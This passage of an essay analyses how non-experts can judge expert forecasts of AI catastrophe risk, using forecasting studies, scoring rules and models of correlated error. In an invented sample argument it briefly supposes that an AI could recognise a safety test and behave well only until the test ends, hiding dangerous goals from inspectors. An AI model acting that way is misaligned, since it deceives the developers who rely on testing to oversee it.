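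Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people who estimate AI risk often reason step by step. Explicit reasoning can reach correct conclusions about events nobody has experienced, as when engineers calculate the load that will break a new bridge. The bridge calculation relies on well-tested laws, however, and no such laws exist for how a society responds to powerful AI. A newcomer who trusts someone's estimate because of the reasoning behind it needs to look at that reasoning, since the person's seniority doesn't show whether it is sound.

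### Three objections to the low validities

Defenders of credentials can object that these studies compared people who were already very similar. The Good Judgment Project required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues) reports that 64% of participants in the first two years had some postgraduate training, and that the group was above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Such a narrow range can hide a real correlation, as it may have done in the 2022 tournament.

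The scores are also noisy, since a result on a few dozen questions includes a lot of luck. The standard correction divides the measured correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which is the score's correlation with a second score for the same people.

Both problems are real, and their size can be estimated. The next table uses the season-to-season correlation of 0.45 as the reliability. This favors the proxies because it counts every change in skill between seasons as luck. The table applies the same figure to the citation study, whose reliability may differ. The last column also assumes that the trait varies twice as much in the general population as in the sample.

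| Proxy | Measured validity | Corrected for luck | Corrected for luck and a narrow sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Citation index, higher figure | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The corrections more than double most of the validities, but the last column describes how well the proxy would work in the general population. A newcomer choosing between an AI professor and an experienced safety researcher is choosing within a narrow group, so the middle column applies. In that column, the citation index reaches at most 0.22, so choosing from the top tenth gains at most 0.39 standard deviations.

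Luck affected scores more in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, because participants answered at most ten questions. If the reliability of those scores was only 0.3, the average correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true validity of about 0.33. Even this most favourable reading of the evidence for reputation among colleagues would give only a 61% chance of picking the better of two advisers.

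The third objection is that findings about geopolitical forecasting are a poor guide to a technical field. Even if a degree is a weak sign of skill at forecasting elections, twenty years of machine-learning research could be a strong sign of skill at forecasting AI. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that the evidence from outside geopolitics and economics is thin, and call for research on whether expertise matters more in other fields. The 2022 tournament offers the objection some support, because domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the AI progress that followed.

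Evidence from other technical fields is less encouraging. One study in the review asked physicians to predict the results of neurology trials. Those who had worked on a trial were slightly, but not significantly, less accurate about it than outside observers, and citations made no difference. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found no relationship between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but its numeracy tests predicted accuracy moderately well. None of these studies is about AI, so seniority may predict accuracy better there, but they show that it can fail to do so even in a technical field.

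The transfer objection is strongest for engineering questions, where AI researchers get the kind of feedback that builds skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein predict, from judgment rather than measurement, that in a public forecasting tournament on existential risk, information from people's CVs would add little and knowledge tests would add a moderate amount.

### Separating the informed from the uninformed

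Credentials can be nearly useless for ranking experts and still be useful for deciding who counts as one. In the 2022 tournament, members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Imagine a pool made up half of people like the participants and half of people like the public, with accuracy varying by one standard deviation within each half. Simply knowing which half someone belongs to would then have a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy, even if no credential predicted anything within either half. (Some of the tournament's participants were there because of their forecasting records, so credentials alone would separate the two halves less cleanly.)

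Other studies also suggest that a little expertise helps and that more adds less. According to CXO Advisory, Tetlock's experts outperformed undergraduates but not professionals from other fields. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar pattern among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their form of address (such as "Dr." or "Mr."), type of employer and age made no clear difference to accuracy. But the 54 who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't.

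A newcomer can use a CV to decide whose estimates to include in an average, then ignore it when setting the weights. Among people who qualify for inclusion, a Nobel Prize is a weak reason to give one estimate more weight. The criteria for inclusion should fit the question. A machine-learning paper shows that its author knows how models work, but not that they know the arguments about catastrophe. Someone who has spent two years working on those arguments may qualify with a much shorter CV.

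## Judging advisers by the quality of their arguments

After using CVs to decide whose estimates to include, a newcomer would naturally read what those people have written to see who argues best. Unlike a job title, an argument is about the question itself, but judging it takes some of the knowledge that the newcomer lacks.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who disagree:

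- the arguments each expert gives, for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
- other people's appraisals of the experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but nobody has one on AI catastrophe. Experts' interests are often easier to look up, and they can matter a lot. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He says that if only one of two experts has a clear bias and there is nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other one. That rule doesn't help much with AI risk, because both sides have interests. Companies want to sell their products, and safety researchers' grants and jobs depend on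 people taking the risk seriously.

A novice can use arguments directly or indirectly. Using an argument directly means believing its conclusion because you have checked that its premises are true and support it. This isn't deference, and a novice can rarely do it, because only specialists can tell whether many of the premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. For example, anyone can find out whether AI companies are competing to build more capable models, but few people can tell whether current training methods would give a much more capable model the goals its developers intended.

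Using an argument indirectly means treating the way someone argues as a sign of how much they know. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and he never answers hers. A novice who can't check the answers still has some reason to think she knows the subject better. Quick, smooth replies are weaker signs, because a well-coached speaker can give them without knowing much.

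Judging advisers by the quality of their arguments means inferring from how well they argue that they know more, and from how much they know that they are right, so it is probably less valid than either inference alone.

### Whether AI catastrophe is a "cognitive island"

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks when outsiders can recognise the experts in a subject. Sometimes it's easy, because a mechanic's customer knows whether the car starts, and everyone knows that planes rarely crash. In number theory, most people can't tell a good proof from nonsense. Particle physics is just as obscure, but outsiders can check it indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. A cognitive island is a subject with no test that outsiders can judge and no link to another subject that has one, so recognising its experts takes expertise in the subject. Nguyen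 thinks the likeliest examples are morality and art.

Anyone can see what new models can do, so the question of whether powerful AI will arrive is not an island. The chance of a catastrophe if it does arrive is much closer to being one. The only conclusive test would be the catastrophe itself. There is no indirect check either, because no product depends on an estimate of that risk the way a reactor depends on physics. A working chatbot shows that its developers know how to train models, but it works equally well whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%.

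Questions about particular safety methods are somewhere in between. Researchers can test a method on today's models, but outsiders struggle to interpret the results. Nguyen calls this sort of near-island a cognitive swamp and suggests that high finance was one before the mortgage crash.

When it takes expertise to recognize an expert, people can fall into what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. They choose advisers using their own judgment, so if that judgment is flawed, they tend to choose advisers with the same flaws, who then make them more confident. This can happen even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. Two newcomers with opposite hunches about AI could read the same ten essays and come away trusting different camps, each more confident than before.

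Anyone but a complete novice can judge advisers to some extent, even in a field with no outside test of expertise. Nguyen describes an academic adviser who keeps challenging his student's considered views with new arguments. After thinking it over, the student usually decides that the adviser's arguments are better, which gives the student good reason to think that the adviser knows more. A newcomer who has spent a few months on AI risk could judge advisers the same way, provided that their own judgment was fairly sound to begin with.

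### Whether novices can apply the criteria

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that a novice can't use criteria like Goldman's to settle a real dispute, because applying them takes the expertise the novice lacks. Success in debate mainly shows preparation and rhetorical skill, so a well-prepared industry advocate can beat a climate scientist. A novice who asks a third party to rate the experts must then decide which third party to trust. Each side accuses the other of distorting interests, and it takes inside knowledge to tell whose incentives distort their judgment more. Track records help when they are clear, but disputes with clear track records tend not to last.

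Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgment on a question in another field, and such judgments are usually unreliable. A novice who judges between two experts does much the same thing with less training.

Levy accepts that people use these criteria, but thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the researchers they employ, but someone who trusts unreliable institutions can apply the same criteria just as carefully and end up trusting the wrong people. Levy would rather improve the information people encounter than instruct novices, for example by getting more reliable news sources to more people.

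Levy asks whether the criteria can show which side to believe. The best reply is that a novice can gain something without settling the dispute. A novice deciding how much weight to give each adviser needs only a sign that correlates somewhat with accuracy. If researchers have already measured that correlation on resolved questions, the novice can use the sign without expertise in the subject. Even software that can't follow an argument can detect some of these signs.

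### How accurate forecasters write

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence. The study analysed the reasons people wrote for their forecasts in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. One dataset covers 485 people recruited for a 2019 tournament through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The other has 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project.

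The researchers were especially interested in comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile within about three months. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which helps in estimating how often they happen. To find comparison classes automatically, the researchers trained a program on 200 texts, half of which used one. Other software rated how far each text weighed competing views ("however") or added reasons for one view ("moreover").

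The table gives correlations with accuracy, so a positive number means people who wrote this way tended to forecast better. A few figures come from Atanasov and Himmelstein's review.

| Feature of the writing | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing competing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Seeing several perspectives and connecting them | 0.17 | 0.28 |
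| Piling up reasons for one view | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Length | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Tentative words such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Talk of the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

Length seems to matter only because longer texts have more room for the other features. In the 2019 data, length had a correlation of more than 0.7 with both comparison classes and weighing competing views. Taking it as exactly 0.7, the correlation between length and accuracy among people who weigh competing views equally often is

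$$\frac{0.12 - 0.7\times 0.20}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.20^2)}} \approx -0.03$$

or practically zero. Among people who write equally long texts, weighing competing views still has a correlation of about 0.16 with accuracy. A newcomer shouldn't be impressed by a 100-page report just because it is long.

Cautious wording isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. It predicted accuracy in 2019 but not in the Good Judgment Project, where training made people more accurate and less tentative. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that in a study of company earnings forecasts, wording that expressed uncertainty was associated with lower accuracy.

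People's reports of how they reasoned are also less useful for judging accuracy than the reasoning they write down. In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of what they wrote.

### What a reader can take from these correlations

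The best of these signs are about as useful as a reasoning test and far more useful than a degree. A newcomer who picks whichever of two forecasters uses more comparison classes will pick the more accurate one 56% to 60% of the time. That isn't enough to justify following one adviser and ignoring the other.

A single essay is a weaker guide to its author's accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues averaged each person's writing scores over at least ten questions, with a mean of about 57 in the 2019 data. If one essay's score has a correlation of 0.5 with its author's long-run average, a validity of 0.3 drops to 0.15, and the newcomer picks the better adviser only 55% of the time. The higher figures from the Good Judgment Project may also partly reflect its mix of forecasters, because some had training or worked in teams, both of which improved their accuracy and changed how they wrote.

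The software measures habits of reasoning, not whether the reasoning is sound. It can detect that someone used a comparison class, but not whether the class suits the question or the numbers are right. These habits still predict accuracy, presumably because people who look for past cases and counterarguments make fewer mistakes on average.

Habits are also easy to imitate. In one Good Judgment Project experiment, some forecasters knew that their written reasons would be judged on how well they followed a set of guidelines, starting with the use of comparison classes. They wrote about 21 more words per forecast, but their accuracy improved by only 0.04 standard deviations. Working in a team added about nine words and improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations. Tournament forecasters also have little reason to write persuasively, whereas people who publish essays on AI risk usually want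 to convince someone. Karvetski and colleagues call for tests in public debates, where persuasion often matters more than accuracy.

On AI risk, some of these signs also favour the sceptics whether or not the sceptics are right. Anyone who argues that AI will be unlike earlier technologies has to talk about the future, while a sceptic can point to the past. Talk of the future may be linked to poor accuracy on three-month questions because little usually changes in three months. If so, the link is no guide to accuracy on questions about whether a large change is coming.

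### What happened when informed people argued

If good arguments were easy to recognise, well-informed people who argued for long enough should come closer to agreeing. The 2022 tournament gave participants an incentive to write helpful reasons, but its experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its 2023 collaboration of 22 people to find out why.

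Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. They also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
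| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times. This overstates the effect of the arguments, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

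Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups still disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

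These disagreements reflected a difference in how the two groups reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both starting points are comparison classes, so a checklist that rewards comparison classes would give credit to both groups, but they disagree about which class AI belongs in.

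A newcomer who finds one side convincing after a weekend of reading should therefore be cautious about treating that as evidence that the side is right. The study's participants spent far longer on the same arguments and understood both sides, but mostly kept the views they started with. The newcomer's reaction may likewise depend more on their starting assumptions than on the quality of the arguments. However, the study had only 22 participants, all chosen for their strong views, and undecided people may respond better to good arguments.

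The participants also relied on each other's judgment. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is most likely because a change of mind among people whose reasoning the participants trust would signal important new information.

### Scoring two arguments with a checklist

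Suppose a newcomer reads two short arguments (both invented for this example).

The argument for worry is that less capable species have often died out after a more capable one arrived, and that AI far more capable than people will probably exist well before 2100. Sceptics expect developers to test such AI before releasing it, but an AI that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. The author puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 15%.

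The sceptic argues that people have predicted that several earlier technologies would end humanity, and none has. The sceptic gives a 90% chance that powerful AI exists by 2100 and a 20% chance that it has dangerous goals. The sceptic puts the chance that developers would miss those goals at only 5%, arguing that they can read a model's goals from its internal workings, and gives a hostile AI that got past them a 50% chance of success. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 0.45%. The sceptic would reconsider if an AI hid its goals from inspectors.

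The newcomer scores each argument on four questions, with 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes.

| Question | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Does it say how often similar things have happened? | 1 | 2 |
| Does it weigh the other side's case? | 2 | 1 |
| Does it give a probability and a date? | 2 | 2 |
| Does it say what would change the author's mind? | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The checklist catches some real faults. The worried author never says what frequency "often" means, or what evidence would lower the estimate. The sceptic doesn't respond to the point about AI recognising tests. But only the top two questions resemble features with measured correlations, and on those the arguments tie at three points each. Even if the sceptic's overall lead means a 55% chance of being the more accurate author, raising the sceptic's weight from 50% to 55% only lowers the combined estimate from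 7.7% to 7.0%.

The checklist misses the sceptic's largest mistake, the claim that researchers can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings. They can't yet do this. A specialist would notice the error at once, but a newcomer would find the claim as plausible as everything else. If developers would miss dangerous goals half the time instead of 5% of the time, the sceptic's own calculation gives 4.5%, ten times the original figure. An equal-weight average of the two estimates then rises to about 9.8%, but the checklist scores don't change. They also wouldn't change if the worried author had falsely claimed that every large model tested so far has tried to escape.

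A newcomer would do better to use the arguments to find the premise that matters most, and then ask specialists about that premise. For example, whether developers can read a model's goals is a much narrower question than whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and researchers can test it on existing models. Specialists from opposite camps are also more likely to agree on it. The newcomer still has to defer, but on a question where the specialists have had some chance to find out if they were wrong.

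## Judging advisers by their agreement with one another

A newcomer who can't check advisers' forecasts against outcomes can still compare the forecasts with each other. If nine specialists put a risk near 5% and a tenth puts it at 60%, most people would doubt the tenth. The agreement among the other nine also seems to be evidence that the risk is near 5%, but its strength depends on whether they reached their estimates independently.

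### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

An intersubjective score measures how close a forecast is to other people's forecasts, so researchers can calculate it before anyone knows the answer. The simplest kind, the proxy score, is the squared distance between a forecast and the group's combined estimate. Suppose Cara, Dev and Eli put the chance of some event at 2%, 6% and 25%, and the combined estimate is their median, 6%.

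| Forecaster | Estimate | Proxy score (lower is better) | Squared error if the right answer is 6% | Squared error if the right answer is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 2% | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0324 |
| Dev | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Eli | 25% | 0.0361 | 0.0361 | 0.0025 |

The proxy scores rank all three forecasters correctly if the right answer is 6%, but they put the most accurate one last if it is 20%. For any two forecasters, the one closer to the consensus is also closer to the truth only if the consensus and the truth lie on the same side of the midpoint between the two forecasters' estimates. The midpoint between Dev and Eli is 15.5%, so the scores rank those two correctly as long as the right answer is below 15.5%, even if the consensus is somewhat wrong.

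*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can resolve. Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for closely predicting the other group's median. If that median is 10%, Eli's forecast of 25% receives a squared-error penalty of 0.0225, while Dev's 6% receives only 0.0016.

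According to the paper, judging advisers by their agreement need not reward guessing what is popular, because if you expect the other group to be careful and unbiased, your best guess at their conclusion is your own best guess at the truth. In its example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to switch. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do the work too.

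The scheme fails if forecasters expect the other group to be biased. Someone who thinks the other group is too optimistic about pandemics will score best by giving an optimistic number. Karger and colleagues would prevent this by recruiting people with strong track records, but nobody has a track record on AI catastrophe.

Reciprocal scoring can also lead people to ignore information that the other group lacks. The paper's remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help with confidential test results at an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

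### How well agreement predicts accuracy

On ordinary questions, closeness to the consensus is the best substitute for a track record that anyone has found. In their reanalysis of the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.60 between people's proxy scores on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. Even with only each person's first forecast on a question, it was 0.52. The next best measure that needs no outcomes, the size of people's updates, reached 0.45. (The reanalysis didn't cover reciprocal scoring, because the tournament hadn't asked people to predict each other's forecasts.)

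With a validity of 0.60, choosing the top tenth of advisers would gain 1.05 standard deviations of accuracy, and a newcomer would pick the better of two advisers 70% of the time. That is far better than choosing by degrees or citations, but below the 75% needed to beat averaging the estimates of two independent advisers.

In a smaller study, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho analysed 175 people who forecast the same events in politics, economics and the pandemic five times. They scored each person by the Brier score that person could expect if the crowd's probabilities were right. These scores had a correlation of 0.66 with actual accuracy on the same questions. They separated bad forecasters from average ones better than good forecasters from the best, which suggests that the method helps mainly by identifying bad forecasters. The person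 with the best score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group, but choosing people this way did not make the crowd more accurate.

An adviser who always agrees with the consensus tells you nothing beyond it. A newcomer who can look up twenty published estimates can average them directly, and gains little from finding the person closest to that average. Scoring advisers by their agreement with one another is more useful as a warning about those whose estimates are far from everyone else's on many questions.

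The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment on incentives. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate people, and a second, the reciprocal group, that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that its forecasts would not be scored. On the main measure, the median person beat the unscored group's average by 0.53 standard deviations in the accuracy group, 0.52 in the reciprocal group and 0.34 in the unscored group. All three medians beat that average because a few very bad forecasts pull it down. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy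 group.

So people who try to predict what good forecasters will say are about as accurate as people who try to predict the outcome itself, at least when the good forecasters know the subject. The experiment doesn't show that someone with a good reciprocal score on AI extinction is right about it.

### When the whole group is wrong

Proxy scores work only if the consensus is roughly right, and on AI progress it often wasn't. Experts and superforecasters together gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 17% on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, including the mathematics benchmark. If three people had forecast such an outcome at 5%, 17% and 50%, scoring them against a 17% consensus would rank the 50% forecast last, even though it was the most accurate.

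| Forecast | Proxy score, with the consensus at 17% | Brier score after the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.014 | 0.90 |
| 17% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.109 | 0.25 |

The most accurate of the three has by far the worst proxy score. Among people whose estimates are above the consensus, the score reverses the order of accuracy, because the estimates closer to the truth are further from the consensus.

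This doesn't mean that a newcomer should prefer outliers. On GDP and employment, the people who departed furthest from the consensus by predicting rapid change did badly. Agreement was a good guide on one kind of AI question but not on the other, where it was misleading, and nobody can yet tell which kind catastrophe resembles. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect intersubjective scores to be the most useful way of spotting skill in a public tournament on existential risk. They also warn that such scores may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views, who are the people a newcomer most needs to find if the consensus on AI risk is wrong.

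### Risk estimates from people who predicted others well

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

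Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates of the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores. Extinction here includes any fall in the human population below 5,000.

| By 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
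| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The experts who best predicted other people's forecasts put the risk of extinction at about a twelfth of the figure for all experts. If that skill, measured by reciprocal scores, correlates with good judgment about risk, a newcomer should lean towards the lower estimates. Hadshar mentions some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-run accuracy, but nobody knows whether they correlate with the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

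There are several reasons not to rely heavily on these results. The top fifth of the experts is only five people, so its median is one person's answer. Superforecasters outscored experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so some may have known what their friends thought.

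This kind of scoring can also favour sceptics when the median is low, whoever is right about AI. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median is 3%, and everyone predicts a figure halfway between their own view and the actual median. A participant who believes 25% predicts 14% and misses by 11 percentage points. A participant who believes 0.1% predicts about 1.6% and misses by less than 1.5 points. The worried participant scores far worse, even though both made the same mistake.

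Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. These participants' long-range forecasts were also unusually extreme, although their short-range ones weren't. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far away. That is a reason to discount the highest estimates somewhat, but people who misjudge their colleagues' opinions haven't necessarily misjudged AI.

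### Forecasts of opinion and forecasts of events

Readers can easily mistake predictions of opinions for predictions of events, as happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Experts predicted what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

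The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After critics objected, it changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario. The probability of a scenario and its expected vote share can differ greatly. The three imaginary panellists below all expect an average vote share of 23%.

| What the panellist believes | Expected vote share | Chance of rapid progress |
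|---|---|---|
| Progress will be moderate, but 23% of colleagues will call it rapid anyway | 23% | 0% |
| Rapid progress has a 23% chance, and the vote will be unanimous either way | 23% | 23% |
| Rapid progress has a 60% chance, but only 35% of colleagues would recognise it, and 5% would vote for it even if it didn't happen | 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 5% = 23% | 60% |

The original wording was right only for the second panellist. If that panellist had reported the most likely vote share instead of the average, the answer would have been zero.

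Such questions are reasonable because "rapid progress" has no objective test, and a vote in 2030 will at least produce a number to score people against. Most of the panel's questions are ordinary forecasts of measurable things. But before deferring to an expert's probability, a newcomer has to check that the expert was asked to give one.

### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Agreement is often the reason people give for taking AI risk seriously, or for dismissing it: hundreds of experts can't all be wrong. They can if they share their errors. Suppose $n$ experts each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

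$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The average of $k$ independent experts would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the crowd is worth, which is the same formula as for correlated forecasting questions:

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Any number, at most |
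|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are equivalent to about two independent ones, and the first five provide most of that benefit. Asking people with different backgrounds helps much more than asking more people from the same camp. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each of two camps but only 0.1 between them, one person from each camp is equivalent to 1.8 independent experts, nearly as many as a hundred people from one camp. Fifty people from each camp are equivalent to 3.3.

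Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors about AI catastrophe are, and the amount they disagree doesn't reveal it. If every expert's estimate is 10 points too high for the same reason, the estimates are as spread out as they would be without that error. The wide range of answers among AI safety leaders therefore shows that their individual errors are large, but it doesn't rule out a large shared error. The best a newcomer can do is look for reasons the experts might share errors.

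### Why experts on AI risk might share errors

One likely reason is that experts defer to each other. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke suspected that few of the people who quote an AI timeline (an estimate of when very capable AI will arrive) had worked one out themselves. Clarke also suspected that they treated each other's views as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

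That October, 91 users of two online forums where people discuss AI risk answered a survey about whom they deferred to on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano were among the next most common answers. The organisers grouped both with Cotra because their views rested on similar assumptions, so averaging the three would have given fewer than three independent opinions. The survey probably understates deference, because respondents chose to take part and some may have been embarrassed to admit that they had no view of their own.

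Deferring can make each expert more accurate while making the crowd less accurate. Suppose a hundred experts make independent estimates, each with an error variance of 1. Each expert then averages their estimate with that of the same famous colleague, whose error variance is also 1.

| | One expert's error variance | Error variance of all 100 averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody defers | 1 | 0.01 |
| Everyone gives the colleague half the weight | 0.5 | 0.25 |

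Each expert's error variance halves, but the average's rises 25-fold because the colleague's error no longer cancels out. The correlation between any two experts' errors is now 0.5, so the average of all hundred is only as accurate as the average of two such experts with independent errors. Proxy scores make this worse by rewarding copying. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom give the same number. The twentieth may have useful information that the others lack, but would get the worst score for closeness to the group. A newcomer talking to an expert should therefore ask what the expert thought before hearing other people's estimates.

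Shared reading has a similar effect, since any mistake in a widely read report affects everyone who relies on it. Some respondents to the timelines survey named Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain. If the report is good, everyone who read it will be more accurate, but each reader's agreement won't be an independent check on it.

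The wording of a question can push everyone's answers in the same direction. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting below its announcement, guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts, most of whom already had views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But nearly every survey of AI risk asks for percentages, so the surveys agree partly because they use the same format.

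Advisers can also share an error because of their employers' interests, which may bias company staff and safety researchers in opposite directions. Asking more people with the same kind of employer doesn't average out this error.

### Who enters the field

Experts can also share an error without influencing each other, because people choose their field partly by what they already believe. For example, among people who study the arguments about AI catastrophe, those who become more worried may be more likely to go into AI safety.

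| Estimate after studying the arguments | People | Share who enter the field | Number who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 5% | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 600 | 1% | 6 |

The 1,000 people estimate 5.1% on average, but the 86 who enter the field average 19%, even though nobody reasoned badly or copied anyone. A newcomer who surveys only the field will get an estimate almost four times the average of everyone who studied the question.

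Selection can work in the other direction too. Machine-learning researchers who decide that their work is dangerous may quit, which would leave the remaining researchers less worried than the original group. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full report quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, which may have added to the selection.

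AI safety researchers can reply that people enter the field because the arguments are good. Nearly all evolutionary biologists accept evolution, and few people think this is because doubters chose other careers. If the arguments for AI risk are strong, the people who study them most closely should be the most worried.

The reply is fair, and we can't refute it with the field's average estimate. Suppose the arguments persuade most people who study them, so that of 1,000 people, 700 come to put the risk at 20% and 300 at 5%. Because changing careers is hard, only 10% of the worried group and 1% of the others enter the field. Those 73 people average 19%, the same as before, but the average among everyone who studied the arguments is now 15.5% instead of 5.1%. To tell the two cases apart, a newcomer needs to know what the people who studied the arguments but didn't enter the field now think.

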